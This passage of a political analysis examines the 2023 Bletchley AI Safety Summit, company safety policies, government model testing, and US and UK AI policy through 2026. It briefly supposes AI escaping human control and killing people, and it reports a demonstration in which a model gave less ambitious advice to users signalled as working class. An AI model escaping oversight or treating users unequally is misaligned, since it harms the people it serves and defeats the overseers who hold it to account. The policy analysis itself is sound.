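The final list of attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, seven international organisations, and 46 academic and civil society bodies. Six of the 46 were advocacy, research or funding bodies in the safety advocates' network: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. RAND also attended. Two more organisations that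 worked on catastrophic risk, Apollo Research and Conjecture, were on the industry list.

The summit's organisers invited a network of AI safety advocates that had been on the edge of policy debate a year earlier. They also invited several of the network's critics and rivals, including the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

### The invitation to China

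In June ministers had spoken of working with "likeminded allies", and in August it was still uncertain whether they would invite China. They eventually invited it, along with Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In his closing speech Sunak recalled that some people had opposed the invitation and others had thought he would never get China to agree to anything. He said both groups were wrong, and that a serious strategy had to start by "engaging all the world's leading AI powers" (UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023)).

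China took part fully on the first day, when Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the discussions. To limit the security risk, the organisers divided the second day. Donelan chaired a session for all the countries, which China's minister joined. Sunak held a separate session on testing models and invited only countries the organisers regarded as like-minded.

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that China had not refused to join the testing agreement, as some people believed, because the organisers had never intended to include it. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, and that testing was intrusive and depended on long-standing security cooperation. His explanation is plausible, but it means that China's presence helped with the broad declaration and the scientific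 report, while the only agreement about examining models left out the country he described as the second-biggest power in AI.

### The discussions on the first day

Participants spent the first day in eight roundtables. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unexpected leaps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society. The other four dealt with what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The Taskforce's researchers opened the roundtables with early results. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when given clues that the user was working class.

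The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the discussions. The group on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made it slightly easier for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The group on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, thought that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones. Its summary suggests that governments might consider tighter restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause".

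Seven months after the White House dismissed the pause letter, the British government published a document that included a pause among possible measures. Ministers stressed that the document was not British policy, and no country proposed adopting a pause.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit's first result was a declaration that the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed to on 1 November. The UK government published the full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

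The signatories began with AI's benefits, then listed problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, which they called "critically important". They then singled out frontier AI, writing that its most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They named misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" as possible causes, and were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

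The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China accepted, used the advocates' own term "alignment", and this was a real gain for them. But it did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". A government could agree that a terrorist might use AI to cause a catastrophe without accepting that AI might escape human control and kill everyone.

The countries committed to very little. They resolved to identify shared risks, develop policies that could differ from country to country, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach, the phrase Sunak's government used for its own policy. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the declaration set no limit on what those developers could build or release.

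Clifford confirmed to MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. New Zealand joined it in October 2024. The signatories had not committed to any specific rule or test, so by 2026 it was difficult to show that any of them had kept or broken the declaration.

### The companies' safety policies

In September Donelan asked leading developers to explain how they managed risk in nine areas. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A later official summary also lists Inflection.

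The government published its own suggested practices on the same day. The most important was "responsible capability scaling", which works like this:

1. Before developing a more powerful model, a company decides which dangers it will monitor and how.
2. It sets levels of dangerous capability at which it will take further precautions, and decides whom to notify if a model reaches one.
3. It says when it would slow or pause development until it had better safeguards.

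This idea brought a conditional form of the pause into government guidance. It differed greatly from the six-month halt in the March letter, because each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether it had reached them. The government said the practices in its guidance were a point of reference and companies did not have to adopt them.

Fifteen academics and other experts compared the companies' policies with the government's 42 suggested practices for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. They found that no company met more than 82 per cent of the practices and that several did much worse. They scored published policies, so a company could do well without following its own. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that company policies did not address important priorities,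 including a government plan for risks that nobody could fix before dangerous systems became widely available.

Companies continued to publish such policies after the summit. At the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised, again voluntarily, to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks.

### The arrangement for testing models

Sunak presented the testing plan as the main achievement of the second day. Ten countries and the European Union took part: the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The nine companies that took part were the seven that had made commitments at the White House in July, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives ten names because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.

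Governments would make sure that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release for dangers to national security and society. The governments also planned to build their own expertise, work towards common methods, and share results where safe. Developers remained responsible for their own safety tests.

Officials described the agreement in stronger terms than its text supports. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. In the testing statement, they only "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. The statement does not specify which models the companies had to submit, how early, or what would happen if a test found something dangerous. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the agreement differed from the access that three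 of the companies had promised in June.

The clearest difference was that more companies and governments now supported the idea. Clifford thought this mattered because competition would tempt companies to shorten their tests. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, he said, and would find that much harder next time. He conceded that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

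By 2026 the agreement had survived mainly through the British institute's voluntary tests. It never gave the institute the power to stop a release, and China had not joined.

In a survey of nine countries that the government released on 27 October, 76 per cent of British respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Sunak had announced his AI Safety Institute the day before, so the survey is better evidence that his policy was politically safe than that public pressure led him to adopt it.

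### The scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio

In October Sunak proposed a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists summarise research for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report to establish the scientific consensus, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio was one of the advocates' most respected allies and had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

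The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) describes a planned review of existing research by Bengio and a group of academics, with advice from experts chosen by the participating countries. Britain would provide the administrative staff. Clifford said the organisers had asked countries not to nominate people with large commercial interests. The resulting report would identify priorities for further research but could not make policy recommendations, and no government had to act on its findings.

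That restriction made it easier for countries with very different policies to take part, but it also kept the report from endorsing a pause, licensing or any other measure. Aaron Bell, an MP, worried that such a report would be out of date almost immediately. Clifford replied that this was why Britain had wanted the next summit after six months instead of a year, and that Bengio had agreed to finish the report in time.

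Bengio's group produced an interim report for the Seoul summit. According to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, it covered "general-purpose" AI, including systems that produce text and images or make automated decisions. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes the first full report as the work of 100 experts, with an advisory panel that included representatives of 30 countries. Another edition followed in 2026. The report became one of the Bletchley summit's most durable results, partly because it required little of governments and companies.

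### Further summits

South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host a full one a year after Bletchley. Clifford regarded these meetings as an achievement in themselves because they would keep the subject on the international agenda and give countries a deadline for showing progress.

Later hosts were free to change the subject. Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that they would hold AI safety summits, but that they could decide the details. The series continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. By then, the hosts had moved the emphasis away from safety.

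### What the advocates gained and failed to gain

| What advocates had sought | What happened at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| Official recognition of loss of control | The declaration included it, and participants devoted a roundtable to it |
| Recognition of the risk of extinction | The declaration left it out, and one roundtable concluded that nobody could rule out an existential threat |
| A pause in frontier development | A roundtable summary mentioned it as a possibility |
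| Independent testing | Governments and companies agreed to it in principle |
| Proof of safety before release | Participants discussed it and left it for later summits |
| Licences or other legal duties | Several participants thought that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis, but governments agreed no law |

The advocates had the most success with proposals that required research or discussion, and the least with proposals that would have let governments stop a company. This fits the theory that company interests limited the results, but governments had their own reasons for caution. China, the European Union, Britain and the United States already had different approaches to regulation, and a declaration with legal duties would probably have had far fewer signatures.

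Participants discussed some demanding ideas, according to the official summary of the summit. One suggestion was that governments should presume certain models dangerous until their developers proved otherwise, and another was that governments should test models during training. The summary does not name the people who made these suggestions, so it does not show whether AI safety advocates raised them or whether ministers took them seriously.

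Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture and one of the most pessimistic people invited, told Perrigo that Britain had done "something really phenomenal" by bringing so many senior people together. He saw the summit as groundwork for policy to be made elsewhere. A small group from Pause AI, which wanted a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, protested outside the gates. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection told reporters that he opposed a pause at the time but thought the industry might have to consider one seriously within about five years.

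### Objections to the guest list and the agenda

On 30 October, non-profit organisations and trade unions criticised the guest list in an open letter to Sunak. The Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and the Trades Union Congress coordinated the letter, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 industry participants had their headquarters in the United States.

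Some attendees were also dissatisfied. Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, who was based in Bangalore, asked why most civil society delegates came from Britain and America. She told Perrigo that the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute complained of "complete industry capture" and feared regulation that would entrench the largest companies.

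Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that critics had greatly exaggerated the divide between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with future ones. He pointed to the published list and to earlier discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others. The list partly supports him, since it included some of the government's sharpest critics, but it contained no trade union. He did not address Marda's complaint that a place at the summit gave her little say in its decisions.

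Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture because the testing agreement put the burden on very large companies and spared small ones. This fairly answers the fear that companies had designed rules to keep out rivals, but it does not rule out subtler influence, since the large companies had accepted only measures they found tolerable.

Critics also accused the organisers of neglecting harms that AI was already causing. Clifford replied that bias was a safety risk, that one roundtable had dealt with social harms, and that the Taskforce had demonstrated class bias in a model. Kak thought the organisers had widened the agenda late in their preparations, and welcomed the change. But Clifford acknowledged that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, and that participants still disagreed about whether discrimination and unequal economic effects were safety issues.

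The same MPs had a more practical objection. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, contrasted Britain's approach with the detailed instructions that the Biden administration was preparing for American agencies. He asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with fake videos of politicians during an election. Mian said he would have to reply later. Tracey Crouch asked why the government had ignored the committee's advice to introduce a narrow AI bill. Mian answered that there was no evidence that regulators lacked powers, but Clark thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if none of them needed new ones.

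That exchange shows the weakness of the government's position better than the dispute over the guest list does. Ministers could reasonably focus an international summit on frontier AI if domestic regulators were dealing with everything else. But a week after the summit, the department still could not say whether one of those regulators had the powers it needed.

### The Musk interview and the Institute for Government's assessments

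On the evening of 2 November Sunak interviewed Elon Musk in front of an audience, and Musk's social media platform carried the conversation. Musk said that China's involvement in the summit had been "essential", which helped Sunak defend inviting China, his most disputed invitation. But the interview also made Sunak look eager for Musk's approval on the day Musk's AI company had joined an agreement about government testing.

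In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023), Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called Sunak's conversation with Musk "oddly deferential". He objected that Sunak had not challenged Musk's predictions that work would become optional and AI would replace human friendship. Gill nevertheless judged the summit a success, although its aims had been narrow. He wrote that two weeks earlier the agreements would have seemed close to the best outcome anyone could expect. Clifford said much the same about the government's expectations that summer.

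Gill had been more doubtful before the event. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill 2023), published after Sunak's speech of 26 October, he questioned whether a prime minister near the end of his term had the standing to lead a global effort while Britain was still working out its own policy. He thought Sunak might be looking for a legacy, but also believed Sunak was sincere, partly because the summit was unlikely to win many votes. His judgment about votes counts against public alarm as the main explanation for the summit, though voters' unease may have made the subject easier to take up.

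In October 2023, Gill proposed judging the gamble by whether, in three years, Britain would be at the forefront of an IPCC-style network and secretariat that set the global agenda on AI. By late 2026, Bengio's report had given Britain a central part in such a network, but the governments that hosted the later summits had set their own agendas. Gill had warned in November 2023 that British influence might already have passed its peak.

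## Divisions and agreement among elites

Political opportunity theorists expect a movement to gain when powerful people disagree, because one side may take up the movement's cause to strengthen its own position. In 2023, scientists argued over whether the danger from AI was real, companies over how to regulate advanced models, and Democratic advisers over which harms to tackle first, while the British and American governments both wanted to lead. Only the scientists' dispute clearly helped the AI safety advocates. Most of what the advocates won that year depended more on the leading companies' agreement than on these disputes.

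### The scientists

When Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning of catastrophe in the spring of 2023, two prominent colleagues publicly disagreed. Yann LeCun of Meta thought AI was still far from human intelligence and that engineers could design later systems to stay under control. Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning group, thought talk of extinction gave large companies a pretext for rules against open-source rivals. LeCun and Hinton both expected machines to outdo people one day, but they disagreed about how soon and about how hard control would be. Nobody could settle either question by experiment in 2023.

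The advocates could benefit from this argument without winning it. After a Senate forum in October, Chuck Schumer told reporters that some attendees were worried about catastrophe and others were not very worried. According to Politico, he concluded, "When it's that severe, we can't take the risk." British officials reasoned similarly before Bletchley, when they found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. A credible minority of experts is enough to persuade a politician who thinks this way, and the advocates had more than that in Hinton and Bengio.

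This reasoning works best for modest precautions, such as a research team or a summit. Burdensome measures are much harder to justify while eminent scientists call the danger remote. In November Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with influence on AI, to restrict open-source models. Lieu was noncommittal, and told Politico minutes later that he was not sure AI posed threats on that scale. The disagreement among scientists therefore helped the advocates get attention and research, but probably hindered their more demanding proposals.

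Some of the disagreement was also kept private. Two biosecurity researchers told Politico that they had seen little or no evidence that AI would significantly increase biological risks. They spoke anonymously because groups linked to effective altruism funded their organisations. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said that many people in technology disagreed with the movement but lacked the money or organisations to argue back. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement". He argued that data on catastrophes would always be scarce because they had not happened yet.

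The scientists' split also differed from the kind the theory describes. Hinton and Bengio became worried and said so, and their quarrel with LeCun followed. They didn't turn to the advocates for help in that quarrel. The split was largely a result of the advocates having gained two allies.

### Companies and investors

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but Meta's leaders did not. Meta published the weights of its language models, so it had much to lose from any rule against releasing powerful models openly. At the Senate hearing where Sam Altman proposed licences, IBM's witness asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay in June that dismissed the fear of extinction and suggested that some companies were exploiting it to gain protection from competitors.

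These differences did not visibly affect the voluntary commitments, since Meta signed them in July and IBM in September. They may have affected how Biden's order treated open models, a question it left to a consultation. Large companies were on both sides of that question, but nothing published shows that Meta's position was the reason for the consultation.

In 2023, no company needed the advocates' support against its rivals. The chief executives could already meet the president and the prime minister, and a small network with few votes could add little to that access.

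By 2026 the position was very different, with industry money funding both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that favours light regulation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had together given the same amount. Anthropic gave about $40 million to organisations linked to Public First, which supports stricter rules, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) traces the spending on that year's congressional elections to divisions within the industry.

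Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won seats in Congress, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many had safe seats. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* said it was unclear how much AI had influenced the congressional results.

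This fits the theory well, because a wealthy company was now paying for the movement's campaigns while its competitors' backers paid for the opposing side. But Leading the Future began in August 2025, so this form of the split cannot explain anything governments did in 2023.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Democratic advisers disagreed about whether to deal first with the harms of existing AI, such as biased hiring software, or with possible catastrophes. Those focused on existing harms had reached the White House earlier. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, reported to Bruce Reed, who later ran the preparation of Biden's executive order. She recalled in *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* that Reed was particularly committed to preventing algorithms from worsening discrimination.

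Reed told the same magazine that he thought Biden shared his view that "both sides of the argument are right". In Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, Ben Buchanan compared AI policy to a decathlon, in which the athlete can't choose the events. CEPA, a think tank, identified measures in the order for civil society groups, for national security hawks and for those who wanted America to lead in technology. Political Wire quoted a more critical assessment that the White House was trying to "paper over the growing tension" between rival factions, some influential in the Democratic Party.

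If so, it worked for a while. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, praised the order's attention to labour, civil rights, privacy and competition in the institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*. She might well have attacked an order that dealt only with weapons and loss of control. Neither camp had to recruit the advocates to defeat the other, because Reed could satisfy both by making the order longer. The dispute changed the order's contents but did not determine whether it would include the safety rules.

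Two days after the signing, as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Harris argued for the broader agenda in a speech in London. The AI Now Institute quotes her as calling existential threats "profound" and then saying that AI was already causing harms which "to many people, also feel existential". The summit still concentrated on frontier AI, but her speech showed that the American government was unwilling to have Sunak's emphasis taken as its own.

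The two camps disagreed most sharply about whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Suresh Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would deal with AI once and then move on, so whichever camp set the agenda would get the only chance to act on its concerns. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an ally of the effective altruists, replied that Washington could and should work on both. Venkatasubramanian's view has a little support from Lieu, who told Politico that very few people were asking him to regulate facial recognition because of bias. Senator Cory Booker said he also worried about existential dangers but stressed that AI was already sorting job applications.

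In the White House, attention to catastrophic risks didn't visibly crowd out attention to near-term ones. There is more reason to suspect that it did in Britain, where a House of Lords committee later concluded that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should pay more attention to near-term risks, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The advocates gained more from the British government, which neglected their rivals, but they also had fewer partners there with a reason to defend those gains.

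### London and Washington

On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Fortune (2023) reported that Sunak hoped to make Britain a hub for AI safety. Biden had similar hopes for the United States. Early that October he told his cabinet, "The rest of the world is looking to us to lead the way", according to a participant. He signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit began. Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute on the summit's first day, six days after Sunak had announced a British one.

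Those dates suggest that the summit gave Washington a deadline, and that neither government wanted to arrive with nothing to announce. But Biden's staff had been preparing executive orders since June, and they were competing with the European Union, which was completing its AI Act, as well as with Britain. The lawyers Raul and Mushka (2024), in *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy*, saw the American effort as a departure from the country's approach to data privacy, where it had let others set the standards.

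The competition probably helped the advocates by speeding up announcements and encouraging each country to create a testing body. But it was hardly an elite division in the theory's sense, because Sunak and Biden did not disagree about whether frontier AI was dangerous, and neither sought the movement's help against the other.

### Agreement between companies and advocates

Agreement may have mattered more than any of these divisions. Heads of leading companies signed the extinction statement alongside scientists and advocates. At the White House in May, officials told four companies to return within a month with ideas for rules to govern them, according to the magazine's profile of Reed. Officials therefore sought the companies' consent from the start.

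The table sets out what happened to five proposals that advocates supported.

| Proposal | Position of companies in 2023 | Result by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by outside experts | Leading companies agreed | Voluntary promise in the United States |
| Government testing before release | Three companies agreed in June, nine by November | Voluntary arrangement in Britain |
| Reports to government on the largest models | Industry groups opposed compulsory reports | Legal duty in the United States |
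| Licences for advanced models | OpenAI in favour, others opposed | Not adopted |
| A pause in training | No leading company agreed to one | Not adopted |

Agreement among elites is consistent with four of the five results, but not with the reporting duty. Biden imposed that duty under the Defense Production Act although industry groups objected, as Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reported. A government with the legal power and the will could act without the companies' consent, but this seldom happened in 2023.

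Agreement among elites also explains the content of government action better than its timing. Altman and Dario Amodei had worried about dangerous AI for years, but their concern produced no commitments to governments until officials asked for them.

### The regulatory capture argument

Critics took the same agreement as a sign of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Their argument about licensing runs as follows:

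1. The leading companies favoured licences for advanced AI.
2. Licences protect established companies from new competitors.
3. Advocates who promoted licences were therefore serving the companies' interests.

The industry had no common position on licensing. Altman favoured it, and Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes Anna Makanju, who led OpenAI's policy work, sitting behind him in the Senate as he proposed licences. Staff of DeepMind and Microsoft also helped write the July paper that explored licensing. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed the idea in June because it "looks like picking winners", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. His opposition counts against the critics' argument, since Anthropic had closer ties to the advocates than any other company.

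Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, argued that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they built less dangerous systems and need not face the same requirements.

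Raji and Levine were thinking of different competitors. As Levine said, a start-up that trains small models would not need a licence under a rule with a high threshold. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would need one, and the cost would be a greater burden for it than for OpenAI. If, for example, getting a licence cost $6 million in staff time and testing, it would add 10 per cent to the cost of a $60 million training run but only 1 per cent to that of a $600 million run. Licences could therefore protect the leaders from their most serious challengers without affecting companies below the threshold. Hanson added that many effective altruists thought a few closely watched companies would be safer, and so were not eager to reduce concentration in the industry.

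The conclusion is less well supported than the claim about competition. No government adopted licences in 2023, so licensing protected no company, and the measures that governments did adopt put little burden on smaller companies. A shared interest in licences also doesn't show whether advocates were serving companies or companies were serving advocates. Jeff Alstott of RAND sent out his licensing plan almost a month before Altman spoke to the Senate, and advocates who feared dangerous models had their own reasons to want licences.

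The companies' later behaviour makes it even harder to believe that they wanted binding rules as a shield. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Only fifteen months after calling regulation "essential", Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed it. Chris Lehane, who took charge of OpenAI's policy work after Makanju, has fought regulation openly, and OpenAI later supported overriding state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence.

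Someone who believes in regulatory capture could answer that companies like rules only when they help write them. On this view, OpenAI welcomed regulation while it was advising the drafters and opposed it once Californian legislators took over. That is plausible, but it is a different charge. The AI Now Institute argues that concern about existential risk strengthened the companies' relationship with government, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. The Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* similarly argues from the right that the White House commitments improved the largest companies' standing with regulators.

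This version has more evidence and doesn't depend on licensing. The companies got prestige, regular access to officials and a part in setting testing standards, and they gave up little in return. The AI Now Institute also says that existential fears often pushed aside action on present harms, but that goes too far, at least for the White House. The institute itself describes Biden's order as a bright spot, and the order did more about discrimination than the nonbinding Blueprint.

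### The growth of party division

In 2023 AI safety did not yet divide the parties. The Republican senator Josh Hawley had joined a Democrat in proposing AI licences, and Mitt Romney, a fellow Republican, had been frightened by what experts told his committee. But within three months of Biden's order, conservatives were preparing to attack its use of emergency powers. "There's not a national emergency", said Senator Mike Rounds, one of the three senators working with Schumer on AI legislation, in an interview with Politico.

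Businesses objected on other grounds. In Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* (2023), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that agencies might issue as many as 90 requests for comment on the order, too many for companies to follow. He also doubted that the Federal Trade Commission could impose broad rules without new authority from Congress.

Criticism then spread from the order to the people behind it. In April 2024, *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, an opinion article in The Federalist, accused effective altruists of assembling a coalition of left-wing groups that wanted power over AI. By the autumn, the parties' election platforms took very different positions on AI, according to Wang's *One Year Into Biden's AI Order* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, calling it excessively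 regulatory, according to the Cato Institute. Nelson, by then at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, condemned the decision in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*.

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors. Open Philanthropy replied that its work was nonpartisan and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concerns. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs. If the donors had bought public opinion, one would expect people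 to share their fear of existential risk.

The parties never became uniformly opposed, however. Eight Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to reject SB 1047. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, Ynet reported. NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* reported that the Republican governor Ron DeSantis questioned subsidies for AI, while the Democratic governors Josh Shapiro and Gretchen Whitmer praised the technology.

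### Whether working with Biden made Republicans hostile

Some advocates have since blamed their own movement for the issue becoming partisan. They argue that the movement took its proposals to the administration in power, that an executive order can't have sponsors from both parties, and that Republicans came to oppose the ideas because Biden had adopted them.

The timing supports them. Republican criticism increased after October 2023 and concentrated on Biden's executive order, including the reporting requirement that the advocates valued most. Senator Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND treated its help with the order as a reason for suspicion. If the movement had worked only through bills with sponsors from both parties, he would have had a less obvious target.

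But Republicans had other reasons to object. Many disliked regulation in general, and Rounds's complaint about emergency powers would have applied to a similar order from any president. Sacks came from venture capital, where many investors opposed the rules on commercial grounds. Trump would probably have revoked the order even without the advocates' few paragraphs, since most of it dealt with matters such as civil rights and labour, which already divided the parties.

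In an order of June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to KNKX's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026). In it he condemned Biden's "burdensome" approach, but Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the two presidents' plans functionally identical in Politico's *Trump’s AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026). Khan had an interest in claiming continuity, and the comparison holds only for voluntary testing, because Biden also required reports. Still, Republicans could accept much of the substance once it came from their own president, which suggests that Biden's name had been part of the problem.

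It also suggests that the hostility was shallower than the advocates feared. The month before Trump signed, more than 60 conservative activists and Trump allies had asked him to make the reviews mandatory. One of them, his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted the government to approve AI models much as it approves nuclear plants, which was stricter than anything in Biden's order.

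## Comparing cases to find which dimension mattered most

In 2023 AI safety advocates had well-placed allies, willing leaders, an alarmed public and companies ready to make promises, all within a few months. Because these favourable conditions coincided, we cannot tell from that year alone which of them mattered. Cases from other times and places are more useful because some of the conditions were missing.

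The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this reasoning in the nineteenth century. A condition was not necessary if governments acted without it, and not sufficient if they failed to act when it was present. The table applies this test to ten cases, using ratings that are judgments based on the public record. "Openness" means readiness to act on catastrophic risk specifically, while "alarm" covers any kind of worry about AI.

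| Case | Public alarm | Allies | Executive openness | Elite division | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington before ChatGPT | Low | Present, some in the White House | Low | Little in public | No policy aimed mainly at catastrophic AI risk |
| London before ChatGPT | Low | Present, mostly in think tanks | Low | Little in public | A passage in the 2021 AI strategy |
| White House, 2023 | High | Present | High | Over which harms to tackle first | Voluntary commitments and an executive order |
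| Downing Street, 2023 | High | Present | Very high | Little inside government | Taskforce and summit |
| Congress, 2023 | High | Present as staff and witnesses | No single executive, but a willing Senate leader | Within both parties | Forums and a framework, but no statute |
| European Union, late 2023 | High | Present | Divided between national governments | Strong | Binding law |
| Britain after July 2024 | No new shock | Present | Moderate | Little | Institute kept, no law on frontier models |
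| Washington, 2025 | No new shock | Present, mostly outside government | Very low | Some among Republicans | Order revoked and institute renamed |
| Washington, spring 2026 | High among security officials | Few known in senior posts | Mixed | Strong | Voluntary early access to models |
| Washington, September to November 2026 | Very high | Present, mostly outside the White House | Low for binding rules | Strong | Voluntary accord and a task force, but no statute |

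### The same allies before and after ChatGPT

Between 2022 and the summer of 2023, the advocates' results changed much more than their network did. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET since 2019, Jason Matheny had joined the White House in 2021, and British think tanks had been briefing officials for years. The closest thing to a success in that period was the American decision in October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but officials justified it mainly by China's military uses of AI. As late as March 2023, the British white paper mentioned existential risk only in a phrase, describing it as high in impact and low in probability.

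Allies were therefore not enough. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, made the best case for alarm as the cause. He doubted that the think tanks had become any better at lobbying and said that the world had changed instead. If better lobbying had been the cause, we would expect new people, money or arguments to have appeared shortly before ministers changed their minds. The first Horizon fellows had taken up their posts in 2022, and RAND received its first large grant for technology policy in April 2023. But the fellows were few and the grant came after the pause letter, so neither can explain much of the change.

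When Sunak announced the summit that June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today, and lawmakers were only starting to think about chatbots. They needed someone to explain the technology, so alarm can account for the sudden demand for the advocates' advice. It accounts less well for what governments did with that advice, because members of Congress had seen the same events that spring.

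### Congress and the White House in 2023

Congress is the most useful comparison with the White House because officials and legislators worked in the same city, read the same open letters and heard from many of the same experts. The advocates arguably had more people in Congress, including Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI.

In the Senate, Schumer held nine closed meetings between September and December, called the AI Insight Forums, at which executives, scientists, union leaders and campaigners advised senators. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, along with legal liability for harm. Neither effort produced a law. Schumer's group published a "roadmap" in May 2024 that mostly asked committees to consider legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan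 moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

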